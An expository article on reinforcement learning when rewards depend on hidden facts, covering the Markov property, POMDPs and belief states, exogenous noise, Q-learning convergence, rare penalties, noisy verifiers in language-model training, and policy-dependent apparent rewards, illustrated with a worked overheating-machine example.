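# Reward functions that depend on facts the agent cannot observe: stochastic rewards, partial observability and the limits of the Markov assumption

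## What does a Markov decision process assume about rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error, from numerical rewards instead of worked examples. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP), assumes that the program's current situation contains everything relevant to what comes next. Many real problems break that assumption. A factory controller cannot measure the wear inside a machine, and an online shop does not know its customer's age, so the same action earns different rewards in situations that look the same. How much harm this does depends on where the hidden difference comes from.

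The program is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. They interact in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives an *observation* and picks an *action*, and one step later it gets a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. In the simplest case the observation is the complete *state* of the environment, and the two words are interchangeable in the next few paragraphs. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent in state 65 takes action 2 and receives a reward of 7. Later it returns to state 65, takes action 2 again, receives 5 and moves to a different state than it did the first time. Kaelbling et al. expect environments to be random in this way, and assume only that the probabilities of rewards and moves stay the same over time (stationarity).

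What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ) = 10. One can read γ as an interest rate or as the probability of living another step.

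A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value function* v(s) of a policy is the expected return for an agent that starts in state s and follows the policy. The *Q-function* q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, regardless of the policy, and follows the policy from then on. Even in small problems, a state's value can differ from the immediate reward for leaving it. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, describe an agent that moves at random on a grid with γ = 0.9. Any move out of one special square gives a reward of 10, but the square's value is only 8.8, because the move puts the agent near the edge of the grid, where it tends to hit the wall and lose a point each time. Any move out of a second square gives a reward of 5, but that square's value is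 5.3, because the expected return from the next square is positive.

### What the definition fixes

An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and one function:

p(s′, r | s, a) = the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given state s and action a.

A Markov decision process specifies a joint probability distribution over the next state and the reward, because the two are often linked. In one textbook example, a robot that collects empty cans may keep searching when its battery is low. Either the battery holds out and the robot finds some cans, or the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot, in which case the reward is −3 and the next state is a full battery. Suppose the battery holds out with probability 0.8 and a search then brings in two cans, worth 1 each. The expected reward for searching is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, although any single search gives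 a reward of either 2 or −3.

In an MDP, the reward for a given state and action can vary. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses R(s, a) for the expected reward, while *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses it for a random variable. The choice hardly matters for finding the best policy. The return is a sum, and the average of a sum depends only on the averages of its terms, so a planner can replace each random reward with its mean. But a reader who takes R(s, a) to be a fixed reward will mistake every varying reward for a violation of the MDP's assumptions.

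The assumption that can break is the *Markov property*. Written out, it requires that

Pr(next state, reward | current state, action) = Pr(next state, reward | current state, action, and all earlier states, actions and rewards)

for every history that can occur. Once the current state and action are on the table, the past adds nothing to the prediction. The textbook calls this a restriction "not on the decision process, but on the state": the state has to contain every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. The property is compatible with any amount of randomness, and it does not require the agent to know the probabilities. It is also separate from stationarity, and Wu (2023), in *MDPs and (PO)MDPs*, a set of lecture slides, lists the two as different assumptions. For rewards it has a concrete consequence. If a run of bad rewards makes another bad reward more likely, while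 the state and action look just the same and the probabilities have not drifted, then what the agent has in front of it is not a state in the required sense.

Two conveniences rest on the Markov property, and later sections depend on both. One is the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γ v(s′)]

where the second sum runs over all next states s′ and rewards r. The term v(s′) stands in for everything that happens after the next step. It can do so only because the route by which the agent reached s′ makes no difference to what follows. If the route does matter, one number per state cannot do that job.

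An agent in an MDP also needs no memory. Wu's slides prove that for any policy that uses the whole history, there is a policy that uses only the current state and produces each state-action pair with the same probability at every time step. The last step of the proof uses the Markov property, and the proof fails without it. If rewards are bounded and discounted, some optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomness.

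### Random rewards, remembered rewards and hidden facts

Three situations can make the same action pay differently on different occasions, and people easily mistake one for another.

The reward may be random. The usual example is a row of gambling machines, each of which pays 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, independently of all earlier pulls. This is an MDP with a single state. A gambler who does not know the probabilities needs the record of past pulls to estimate them, but the record is of no use to one who does.

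The reward may also depend on history that the agent has seen. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove describe a coffee-delivery robot whose designers want to reward a delivery only if somebody asked for coffee, perhaps within the last k steps. Two deliveries that look identical can then receive different rewards. *Rewarding Behaviors* calls such a problem a decision process with non-Markovian reward, and defines it as an MDP except that the reward is a function of the whole sequence of states so far, R(s₀, …, sₙ), instead of the current state alone. The robot always knows what state it is in, and the effects of its actions are Markovian.

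Such a reward function can't be written as a table, because there are infinitely many possible histories. Bacchus and colleagues write it as a short list of logical formulas about the past, each with a reward that the robot receives at every state where the formula is true. A formula can express "coffee delivered now, and a request at some earlier point", and others can reward only the first delivery after a request, or give a larger reward for a faster one. Their algorithm then adds a label to each state that records only the history needed to evaluate the formulas. For coffee within three steps of a request, a label with four values would do: no recent request, or a request one, two or three steps old. On the enlarged set of states the reward is Markovian again, and ordinary methods for MDPs apply. The robot isn't missing any information, but finding a small label by hand can take some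 ingenuity, which is why they automated it.

The remaining possibility is that the reward depends on a *hidden fact*, a variable that affects reward or dynamics and is absent from the observation. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use the running example of an online shop that suggests products to a visitor and earns a profit at checkout. The shop may be unable to observe the visitor's age, which is an *exogenous* hidden fact because the agent's actions do not influence it. The shop may also be unable to observe the visitor's willingness to go on shopping, which is an *action-dependent* hidden fact because it shifts during the visit and a series of bad suggestions can reduce it. This difference matters for much of what follows because the effect of an exogenous fact often averages out, whereas with an action-dependent fact the averages themselves change when the agent changes its behaviour.

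### Partial observability

The standard model for hidden facts is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has an underlying MDP whose state includes the hidden facts, and the Markov property holds for that state. The agent receives only an observation, drawn with a probability that depends on the new state and the last action. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates the range of cases this covers with two states and two observations. A sensor that is right 80% of the time gives the matching observation with probability 0.8 in each state. If both states produce the same observation with probability 1, the state is completely hidden.

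*State aliasing* occurs when different underlying states produce the same observation. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) used the older name, perceptual aliasing, and found that it destabilised the reinforcement learning algorithms of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) gives the example of a robot that can see only forwards and must decide whether to back up, which depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it. Chrisman uses the term only for cases like this, where situations that look the same call for different actions. The wider sense, which covers any states that share an observation, is more useful here because aliased states can distort what an agent learns about its rewards even when the best action is the same in both.

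An agent that remembers its actions and observations can still work out which hidden states are likely. Its *belief state* is the probability distribution over hidden states given that history. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) give an example with four squares in a row, numbered from west to east. The agent can recognise the third square, which is the goal, but the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts by giving each of the three ordinary squares a probability of one third, then moves east and does not see the goal. It probably did not start in the second square, because a successful move from there would have reached the goal. The probabilities for squares one, two and four become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are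 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent is probably in the fourth square, even though both observations were the same.

The general rule behind these numbers is Bayes' theorem:

b′(s′) ∝ Pr(o | s′, a) Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The formula applies the effects of action a to the old belief b, weights each resulting state by how likely it makes the new observation o, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The reward does not appear in the formula, and it counts as evidence only if the modeller includes it in the observation. The formula also requires the transition and observation probabilities, which a learning agent usually does not have at the start.

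The belief state is itself Markovian, so no further detail about the past would improve the agent's predictions. One can therefore treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs, and in which the expected reward of an action is the average of its rewards over the hidden states, weighted by the belief. These beliefs come from a correct model, so they match the real frequencies of the hidden states. The agent therefore does not earn reward merely for believing that it is somewhere good, although Kaelbling and colleagues admit that it can look that way. The new MDP has infinitely many states, one for every possible probability distribution over the hidden states.

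These ideas came out of control theory and operations research. Monahan's *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (1982) traces the first explicit POMDP model to Drake. Åström (1965) set out the problem for stochastic control in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, which Spaan counts among the origins of the belief state. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, Smallwood and Sondik (1973) gave an algorithm for computing the best policy when a limited number of steps remain, with machine maintenance as their example. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) then connected this work to planning research in artificial intelligence.

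### A machine that runs hot

The running example from here on is a much simpler machine. At each step, the agent runs it either fast or slow. Running it fast makes it hot for the next step, and running it slow leaves it cool. The reward for running it fast is +2 if the machine is cool and −4 if it is hot. The reward for running it slow is always 0.

| Temperature now | Action | Reward | Temperature at next step |
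|---|---|---|---|
| cool | fast | +2 | hot |
| hot | fast | −4 | hot |
| cool | slow | 0 | cool |
| hot | slow | 0 | cool |

If the state includes the temperature, this is a deterministic MDP, since every row happens with probability 1. But the agent cannot see the temperature and gets the same observation at every step, so the two states are completely aliased. It also follows a *memoryless policy*, which chooses action probabilities from the current observation alone, so its choices cannot depend on the last action.

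Here are twelve steps from a machine that starts cool. The agent has no access to the last column.

| Step | Action | Reward | Temperature (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast | +2 | cool |
| 2 | fast | −4 | hot |
| 3 | slow | 0 | hot |
| 4 | fast | +2 | cool |
| 5 | slow | 0 | hot |
| 6 | slow | 0 | cool |
| 7 | fast | +2 | cool |
| 8 | fast | −4 | hot |
| 9 | fast | −4 | hot |
| 10 | slow | 0 | hot |
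| 11 | fast | +2 | cool |
| 12 | slow | 0 | hot |

Fast gave a reward of +2 four times and −4 three times, in the order +2, −4, +2, +2, −4, −4, +2. Nothing in the machine is random, and the column of actions shows that each −4 comes directly after another fast step. Someone who saw only the list of rewards might well take it for the output of a slightly biased coin.

After the first step, the agent's previous action determines the temperature. For an agent that remembers that action, or anyone who keeps the log, the reward therefore depends on visible history, as it does for the coffee robot. Adding a label with two values to the state solves this problem. For an agent with a memoryless policy, the temperature is a hidden fact that depends on the agent's own actions.

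## When is a hidden cause of reward only noise?

An online shop that cannot see its visitors' ages can ignore age if it makes only one suggestion per visitor. Suppose that 30% of visitors are young, that suggesting a game earns a profit of 10 from a young visitor and nothing from an older one, and that suggesting a book earns 4 from anybody. The game earns 3 on average, so the shop should suggest the book. If it could see ages, it would earn an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 per visitor, but without them it cannot average more than 4.

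The shop can treat age as noise because each visitor's age is drawn independently and nothing in the shop's records helps predict it. If one visitor receives several suggestions, their age is the same for all of them, and averaging over age is safe only under stricter conditions.

### A fresh draw at every step

Call the current observation o, the action a and the hidden fact h, and suppose that these three together fix the probabilities of the reward r and the next observation o′. An agent that knows only the history of observations, actions and rewards then faces the probabilities

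Pr(o′, r | history, o, a) = Σₕ Pr(h | history, o, a) Pr(o′, r | o, a, h)

The history appears only in the first factor, the probability of each value of h. If it makes no difference there, that factor is simply P(h | o, a), and the whole right-hand side depends on o and a alone. This is the Markov property, with the observation in the role of the state. The problem is an ordinary MDP with mean reward

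r(o, a) = Σₕ P(h | o, a) r(o, a, h)

and with transition probabilities averaged in the same way. Everything that holds for MDPs now holds here, so an agent that maximises expected return needs no memory and loses nothing by ignoring h, compared with any other agent that sees what it sees.

The condition allows the hidden fact to depend on the current action, as when a risky manoeuvre makes a fault more likely, and to affect the next observation as well as the reward. But the hidden fact must not depend on earlier events in a way that o and a fail to capture. The temperature of the machine that runs hot breaks this condition because it depends on how the agent ran the machine earlier. Running the machine fast gives a reward of +2 every time if the agent always runs it slow in between, and −4 if it never does.

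Wan, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same averages for problems in which all the randomness comes from one exogenous variable, drawn independently at every step. Their main example is a shop managing its stock. Customer demand determines the profit and the stock left over, but a shop that sells out never learns how many more customers would have bought something. They also prove the converse, that any finite MDP with finitely many possible rewards is equivalent to one in which a hidden exogenous variable causes all the randomness. At each step, the hidden variable specifies a next state and a reward for every combination of state and action, and the agent gets the pair for its current state and chosen action. With two states, two actions and two possible rewards, the variable needs up to 2⁴ × 2⁴ =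 256 values. Mathematically, then, a random reward is equivalent to a reward that depends on a hidden fact drawn independently at each step.

Seeing the exogenous variable after each step would still help a learner, even though it comes too late for that step's decision. Wan and colleagues measure this benefit by *regret*, the total shortfall from the expected return of the best policy. Over K episodes of H steps, the lowest achievable regret grows like Hd√K if the variable stays hidden and like H√(dK) if the agent sees it afterwards, where d counts the independent ways in which the variable's distribution can affect rewards and transitions. With d = 16, hiding the variable increases this regret by roughly a factor of four.

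### What Q-learning requires of the noise

An agent that does not know the averages has to learn them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for this, keeps a table with one entry per observation and action. After each step it moves one entry part of the way towards a target:

Q(o, a) ← (1 − α) Q(o, a) + α [r + γ max Q(o′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′ and the step size α lies between 0 and 1. The target contains a single random reward and a single random next observation. As Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh point out in *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, it is nevertheless an unbiased estimate of the update that a planner with full knowledge of the probabilities would make from the same table. The errors have mean zero, and small steps average them away.

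The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, a random reward with bounded variance, and step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose squares have a finite sum. Setting α = 1/n at the n-th update of an entry satisfies both step-size conditions. The infinite sum lets the estimate reach the correct value from any starting point, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of the noise shrink to zero. The agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often, because the sum for each entry can only be infinite if that entry is updated infinitely many times.

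Watkins and Dayan's earlier proof that Q-learning converges assumed bounded rewards. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, needed only finite variance. The values that Q-learning converges to depend on the random rewards only through their means. The reward may also be correlated with the next state, which matters here because one hidden fact often drives both. In the proof, this correlation doubles one bound and changes nothing else. More recently, *Quantile of Means* (2026) extends a near-optimal regret bound to losses with no upper limit, provided that they are non-negative and have finite variance. The learner need not know the variance, and the bound gets worse by a constant factor.

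Tsitsiklis assumes that the algorithm's random samples are independent draws, however. A fresh hidden fact fits that assumption, but a persistent one does not.

### A fact that persists

Now suppose that each visitor stays for ten suggestions and the shop learns the profit after each one. The visitor's age stays the same throughout. The averages are still 3 for a game and 4 for a book, and always suggesting books earns 40 per visit. But the shop can do better by suggesting a game first, then continuing with games if it earns something and switching to books if it doesn't. A young visitor then brings in 100 and an older one 36, for an average of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 36 = 55.2. This works because the first reward is evidence about the hidden fact, the visitor's age, and the averaged MDP has no way to represent that evidence.

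For policies that make no use of past rewards, the averaged MDP is still exact. This holds if the hidden fact is exogenous, affects only the rewards, and has the same distribution P(h) at every step, and if nothing else links it to the observations. The argument is short. Neither the environment nor the policy refers to h or to anything that h has influenced when the next observation and action come about. The sequence of observations and actions is therefore independent of the hidden fact, and

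E[rₜ | observations and actions up to t] = Σₕ P(h) r(oₜ, aₜ, h) = r(oₜ, aₜ)

The discounted sum of these terms is the policy's expected return, which is the same as in the averaged MDP. This holds whether the fact persists for one step or forever, because the argument only uses its distribution at each step separately.

Every one of these conditions is necessary, and the shop can serve to show what goes wrong without it:

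- *The fact must be exogenous.* A visitor's willingness to go on shopping is not, so the average profit from a suggestion depends on what the shop suggested before.
- *It must affect only rewards.* Suppose the shop has a separate page for games. If it merely offers a link, and only young visitors click on it, then a game earns 10 on that page every time. If it sends everybody there, a game earns 3. The observation and the action are the same, and nobody's age has changed, but the route to the page has selected the visitors.
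- *Its distribution must stay the same.* If all visitors are old in the morning and young in the afternoon, a game earns 0 or 10 depending on the hour. A shop that does not look at the clock has no single r(o, a) to learn.
- *The policy must ignore past rewards.* Under the rule that tries a game first, young visitors get ten games each and older ones get one. The average profit per game in the shop's records is 30/3.7 = 8.1, although a game is worth 3 with a randomly chosen visitor.

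The last condition is easy to violate by accident, because a learning algorithm is a policy that responds to rewards. If it changes its table during a visit, its next suggestion depends on the visitor's age. The shop can avoid this by updating the policy only between visits.

Some hidden facts are harmless even without all these restrictions. If a fact adds the same amount to the reward whatever the agent does, it cannot change which policy is best. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) proves this for exogenous variables that the agent can see, even if they also influence the rest of the problem. The reward has to be a sum of two parts, one of which depends only on the exogenous variables. The value function then also splits into two parts, and a planner can drop the exogenous part because no policy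 can affect it. In the paper's example, the controller of a mobile phone network gets a penalty for every user with a slow connection. Most of the variation in the penalty comes from news events, traffic accidents and the weather, and the controller's settings make only a small difference.

Dropping the exogenous part of the reward usually speeds up learning, but not always. If B is the exogenous part of the return and C is the rest, then Var(B + C) = Var(B) + Var(C) + 2 Cov(B, C), so removing B reduces the variance only if Var(B) > −2 Cov(B, C). If B and C tend to cancel, as in a hedged investment, the total return can vary less than C, the part the agent controls.

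### The price of a rare penalty

An average reward is of little use to an agent that has not had time to estimate it. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 1, but a hidden fault subtracts 100 with probability 0.02, independently at each step. The mean reward is 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1, so the agent should prefer a safe action that always gives 0. But after 30 tries of the risky action, there is a 0.98³⁰ ≈ 55% chance that the agent has seen no faults and estimates the action's mean reward as exactly 1.

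The standard deviation of one reward is 100 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 14, and the standard error of the average is 14 divided by the square root of the number of tries.

| Tries | Chance of no fault so far | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 13% | 1.4 |
| 200 | 2% | 1.0 |
| 784 | less than one in a million | 0.5 |

After 784 tries, the true mean is two standard errors below zero, and the chance that the risky action still looks better than the safe one is about 1%. Dietterich and colleagues use a more cautious rule, Chebyshev's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It guarantees that after Var/(δε²) tries, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, that is 196/0.05 = 3,920 tries.

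The square of the error in the denominator is typical of the field. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how much experience an agent needs to be nearly optimal with high probability, Steier (2025) gives the rate for a finite MDP as SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is the error. Halving the error quadruples the number of episodes. Steier argues for such guarantees because an average over a long period of learning can hide harm that nobody would accept, as in a clinical trial that keeps assigning a harmful treatment until the algorithm converges. Here, trying the risky action 784 times causes approximately 16 faults and an expected loss of 784.

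The agent can avoid the loss if a warning light shows the fault at every step, including those on which the agent plays safe. If it also knows how much reward a fault loses, it can estimate the risk without ever taking it. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, build on this idea. Since actions do not influence an exogenous process, a record of it is unbiased evidence about all policies, including those never tried. They show that an agent can get close to the optimum by always taking the action that currently looks best, without deliberate exploration, provided it sees the exogenous variable and knows how rewards and transitions depend on it. They also prove that without that knowledge, the same strategy can keep losing reward at a constant rate.

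The common practice of keeping the step size fixed, instead of letting it shrink, makes rare penalties harder to learn. With α = 0.1 and no later rewards to consider, one fault takes the estimate from 1 to −9, and 22 tries without a fault bring it back above zero. Faults are 50 tries apart on average. If the agent keeps trying the action, the estimate is on the wrong side of zero about 60% of the time, however long this goes on. Reducing the standard deviation of the estimate to 0.5 would require an α of about 0.0025. Dietterich and colleagues also point out that Q-learning needs a very small learning rate when exogenous rewards are noisy.

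The other habit is to stop exploring early. Suppose the fault has a probability of only 0.005, so the risky action is a good one, with a mean reward of +0.5. An agent that always prefers the higher average will abandon it if a fault occurs in the first 99 tries, which has a 39% chance of happening. The agent then collects no more data on the action, so it never learns that it was unlucky. An estimate that is too high tends to be corrected, because the agent keeps taking the action and collecting data.

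### Taking the maximum of noisy estimates

The target in Q-learning contains a maximum, and the maximum of several noisy estimates is too high on average even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of the ten estimates then averages 0.77.

Rare penalties make this worse. Suppose the agent has ten risky actions like the one above, each with a mean of −1, and a safe action worth 0. After 30 tries of each, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one risky action has never produced a penalty, so the agent will almost certainly value the situation at 1 instead of 0. Q-learning then uses this estimate to update its estimates for earlier situations, which is called *bootstrapping*. If an error of b enters at every step of a long chain, the total can reach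 γb/(1 − γ), or 9b for γ = 0.9.

This bias is consistent with the convergence theorems because it disappears as the estimates become exact. Until then, which can be a long time, it draws the agent towards the actions it knows least about. In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed *double Q-learning* as a remedy. The agent keeps two tables and updates only one of them at each step. To update the first table, it finds the action that looks best according to the first table but takes that action's value from the second. Luck that made an action look good in one table is unlikely to recur in the other. With the ten risky actions, the first table will still pick one that has not yet lost, but that action's value in the second table averages −1. The true value of the situation is 0, so the estimate is now too low by 1 instead of too high by 1. An underestimate usually does less harm because it does not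 attract the agent.

### When the spread itself matters

Replacing a random reward with its mean is justified only if the mean is all that matters. Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a warehouse that can hold two units. Ordering two units costs 8, and each sells for 8. Demand is zero, one or two units with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so an empty warehouse that orders two units makes −8, 0 or +8. A reward table that lists only the mean, 0, gives the correct expected return but omits the one-in-four chance of losing 8.

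Their main concern is *Value-at-Risk*, a measure from finance based on the probability that a loss exceeds some threshold. It depends on the whole distribution of the return. They enlarge the state to include the latest transition and its reward, which makes the reward a fixed function of the state without changing the distribution of returns.

When a hidden fact persists across tries, the average reward does not determine the risk. If an agent takes the risky action 100 times and each try has an independent 2% chance of a fault, the total reward has a mean of −100 and a standard deviation of 140. If a single draw at the start instead decides whether all 100 tries are faulty, with the same 2% chance, the mean is still −100 but the standard deviation is 1,400. The agent then has a 98% chance of gaining 100 and a 2% chance of losing 9,900.

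*Distributional* reinforcement learning methods estimate the whole distribution of the return instead of its mean. They have a well-defined target when the hidden fact is fresh, because the spread is then a property of the averaged MDP, but they can get the spread badly wrong when the fact is persistent. A method that builds up the distribution one step at a time, from the current observation alone, treats the rewards on successive steps as independent, so in this example it would estimate the spread as 140 instead of 1,400.

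### Learning from rewards that are often wrong

Much of the recent evidence on heavy reward noise comes from language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes answers to problems in mathematics or programming, and an automatic checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose the checker makes mistakes at random. It rejects a correct answer with probability FN and accepts a wrong one with probability FP. Each mistake is then a hidden fact with a fresh draw, and averaging gives a mean reward of 1 − FN for a correct answer and FP for a wrong one. The difference is

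J = 1 − FN − FP

As long as J is positive, correct answers have a higher mean reward than incorrect ones, and the best policy is the same as with a perfect checker. A checker that rejects 40% of correct answers and accepts 40% of incorrect ones still has J = 0.2.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed how this affects learning in a simplified mathematical model of training. The share of wrong answers shrinks to zero if J > 0, stays constant if J = 0 and grows until wrong answers dominate if J < 0. When J > 0, noise therefore affects only the speed of learning, but the slowdown can be considerable: if the checker ever rejects correct answers, the share of wrong ones eventually falls like 1/t, where t is training time, instead of 1/t² with a perfect checker. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on Python problems with artificial noise, accuracy rose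 or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

Real training runs end before the noise has averaged out, and J alone does not predict their results. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, report that at J = 0.3 the models of Rad and colleagues scored 16.0 if most errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances, against 20.8 with clean rewards. Some models learn well despite the noise. In one experiment in the synthesis, the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still went from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% after training with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) ties such differences to how well a model suits the task before training starts, and reports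 that correct rewards beat every alternative.

How errors cluster also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested noise that affects a whole group of answers to the same problem at once. At noise rates of 5% to 20%, the model Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 percentage point of its noise-free score, and at 30% it lost 2.0 points. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same line of experiments, noise on just 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

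*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), by contrast, found no safe level of noise, with measurable losses at 20–30%. The source of the noise helps reconcile the two results. As Gupta and Joshi note, the incorrect reference answers in this study were the model's own mistakes, so a model that repeats such a mistake gets a reward of 1 every time. The problem is still an MDP with a well-defined r(o, a), and more data will give a more precise estimate of it, but on those questions the wrong answer has the highest mean reward.

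## Why do apparent rewards and transition probabilities change with the policy?

The average reward for an action is fixed only if each value of the hidden fact occurs with a fixed frequency. On the machine that runs hot, that frequency depends on how often the agent runs it fast, so two agents with different policies record different averages for the same action after the same observation. More data would make each average more precise but would not remove the difference.

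### An average with moving weights

Suppose the agent gets observation o and takes action a. Several hidden states s may lie behind o, and the mean reward in each of them is R(s, a). The average reward that the agent records is then

r_π(o, a) = Σₛ P_π(s | o, a) R(s, a)

This is the *apparent reward* under the policy π. The *apparent transition probability*, the frequency with which observation o′ comes next, has the same weights:

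T_π(o′ | o, a) = Σₛ P_π(s | o, a) Σₛ′ Pr(s′ | s, a) Pr(o′ | s′)

The environment determines the rewards R(s, a), the transition probabilities Pr(s′ | s, a) and the observation probabilities Pr(o′ | s′), so changing the policy does not affect them. The policy affects the apparent rewards and transition probabilities only through the *occupancy weights* P_π(s | o, a), which are the long-run probabilities of each hidden state s given the agent's observation o and action a.

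In 1994, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, defined such weights for memoryless policies. A memoryless agent picks its action from o alone, so the action carries no extra information about s, and Bayes' theorem gives

P_π(s | o) = Pr(o | s) d_π(s) / Σₛ′ Pr(o | s′) d_π(s′)

Here d_π(s) is the share of all steps that the environment spends in state s. The agent's actions affect which states the environment visits, so changing the policy generally changes these shares. Singh and colleagues assume that the shares converge in the long run to values that do not depend on the starting state.

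For an agent with memory, the action does carry information about whether the machine is hot. Suppose the agent alternates between fast and slow. The machine is hot on half of all steps, but never when the agent runs it fast, so every fast run earns +2.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) computes the weights with later steps discounted by γ, as in the return. If the machine starts cool and the agent runs it fast with probability q at every step, the weight on "hot" is γq instead of q, because the cool first step counts for more. Allen and colleagues call the MDP with these averaged rewards and transitions the *effective MDP model*. An agent implicitly works with this model when it treats its observations as states.

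If the observation is the state, all the weight falls on one state and d_π cancels out of the formula, so planning in an ordinary MDP doesn't require knowing how often the agent visits each state. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, point out a problem that hidden states create for policy iteration, a standard planning method that evaluates a policy and then improves its choices at all time steps at once. A new choice at one step changes the mix of states at later steps, so the values that justified the later choices are out of date. Their algorithm changes the policy at a single time step and recalculates before moving to another. The return never falls, and the algorithm stops at a policy that no change at a single step can improve, although a better policy may exist.

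In all these cases, the policy affects the environment only through the actions the agent has taken. An environment that responds to the policy itself, for instance by predicting what the agent would do, poses a different problem.

### Two calculations on the machine

Suppose the agent runs the machine fast with probability q at each step, independently of everything else. The machine is hot exactly when the previous action was fast, so after the first step it is hot with probability q. A fast run earns +2 on a cool machine and −4 on a hot one, which gives an apparent reward of

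(1 − q) × 2 + q × (−4) = 2 − 6q

The same arithmetic gives the average reward for running fast in the machine's twelve-step log. The machine was already hot at the start of three of the seven fast runs, so the average of those seven rewards is 2 − 6 × 3/7 = −4/7.

The average reward per step, counting slow runs as 0, is q(2 − 6q), which peaks at 1/6 when q = 1/6. At that rate a fast run appears to earn +1 and a slow run 0. An agent that therefore runs the machine fast more often, moving to q = 1/2, will find that fast runs now earn −1. The estimate of +1 was correct for the old policy, but it didn't include the loss each extra fast run causes by heating the machine, which appears in the next step's reward.

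Transition probabilities change with the policy in the same way. Suppose a lamp is on if the previous step was a fast run on a hot machine, and off otherwise. The agent can see the lamp but ignores it, and still runs the machine fast with probability q, independently at each step. How often does a fast run turn the lamp from off to on?

The lamp is on exactly when the last two actions were both fast, so it is off with probability 1 − q². For the machine to be hot while the lamp is off, the last action must have been fast and the one before it slow, which has probability q(1 − q). Therefore

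P_π(hot | lamp off) = q(1 − q) / (1 − q²) = q / (1 + q)

A fast run switches the lamp on if and only if the machine is hot, so the probability that the machine is hot when the lamp is off is also the apparent probability that a fast run takes the lamp from off to on. With q = 1/6, on average one step in 36 follows two fast runs and has the lamp on. Of the other 35, five follow a slow run and then a fast one, so the machine is hot with probability 5/35, or 1/7. With q = 1/2, the four possible pairs of earlier actions are equally likely. The lamp is off after three of them, and the machine is hot after one of those three, so the probability is 1/3.

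| Probability of running fast (q) | Apparent reward of fast, without the lamp | Apparent reward of fast, lamp off | Apparent chance that fast turns the lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | +1 | +1.14 | 1/7 |
| 1/3 | 0 | +0.5 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | −1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The lamp is deterministic, so a 1/7 estimated from a long log would depend on how the operator ran the machine. When the lamp is on, however, the only possible hidden state is hot, so a fast run earns −4 and keeps the lamp on under any policy.

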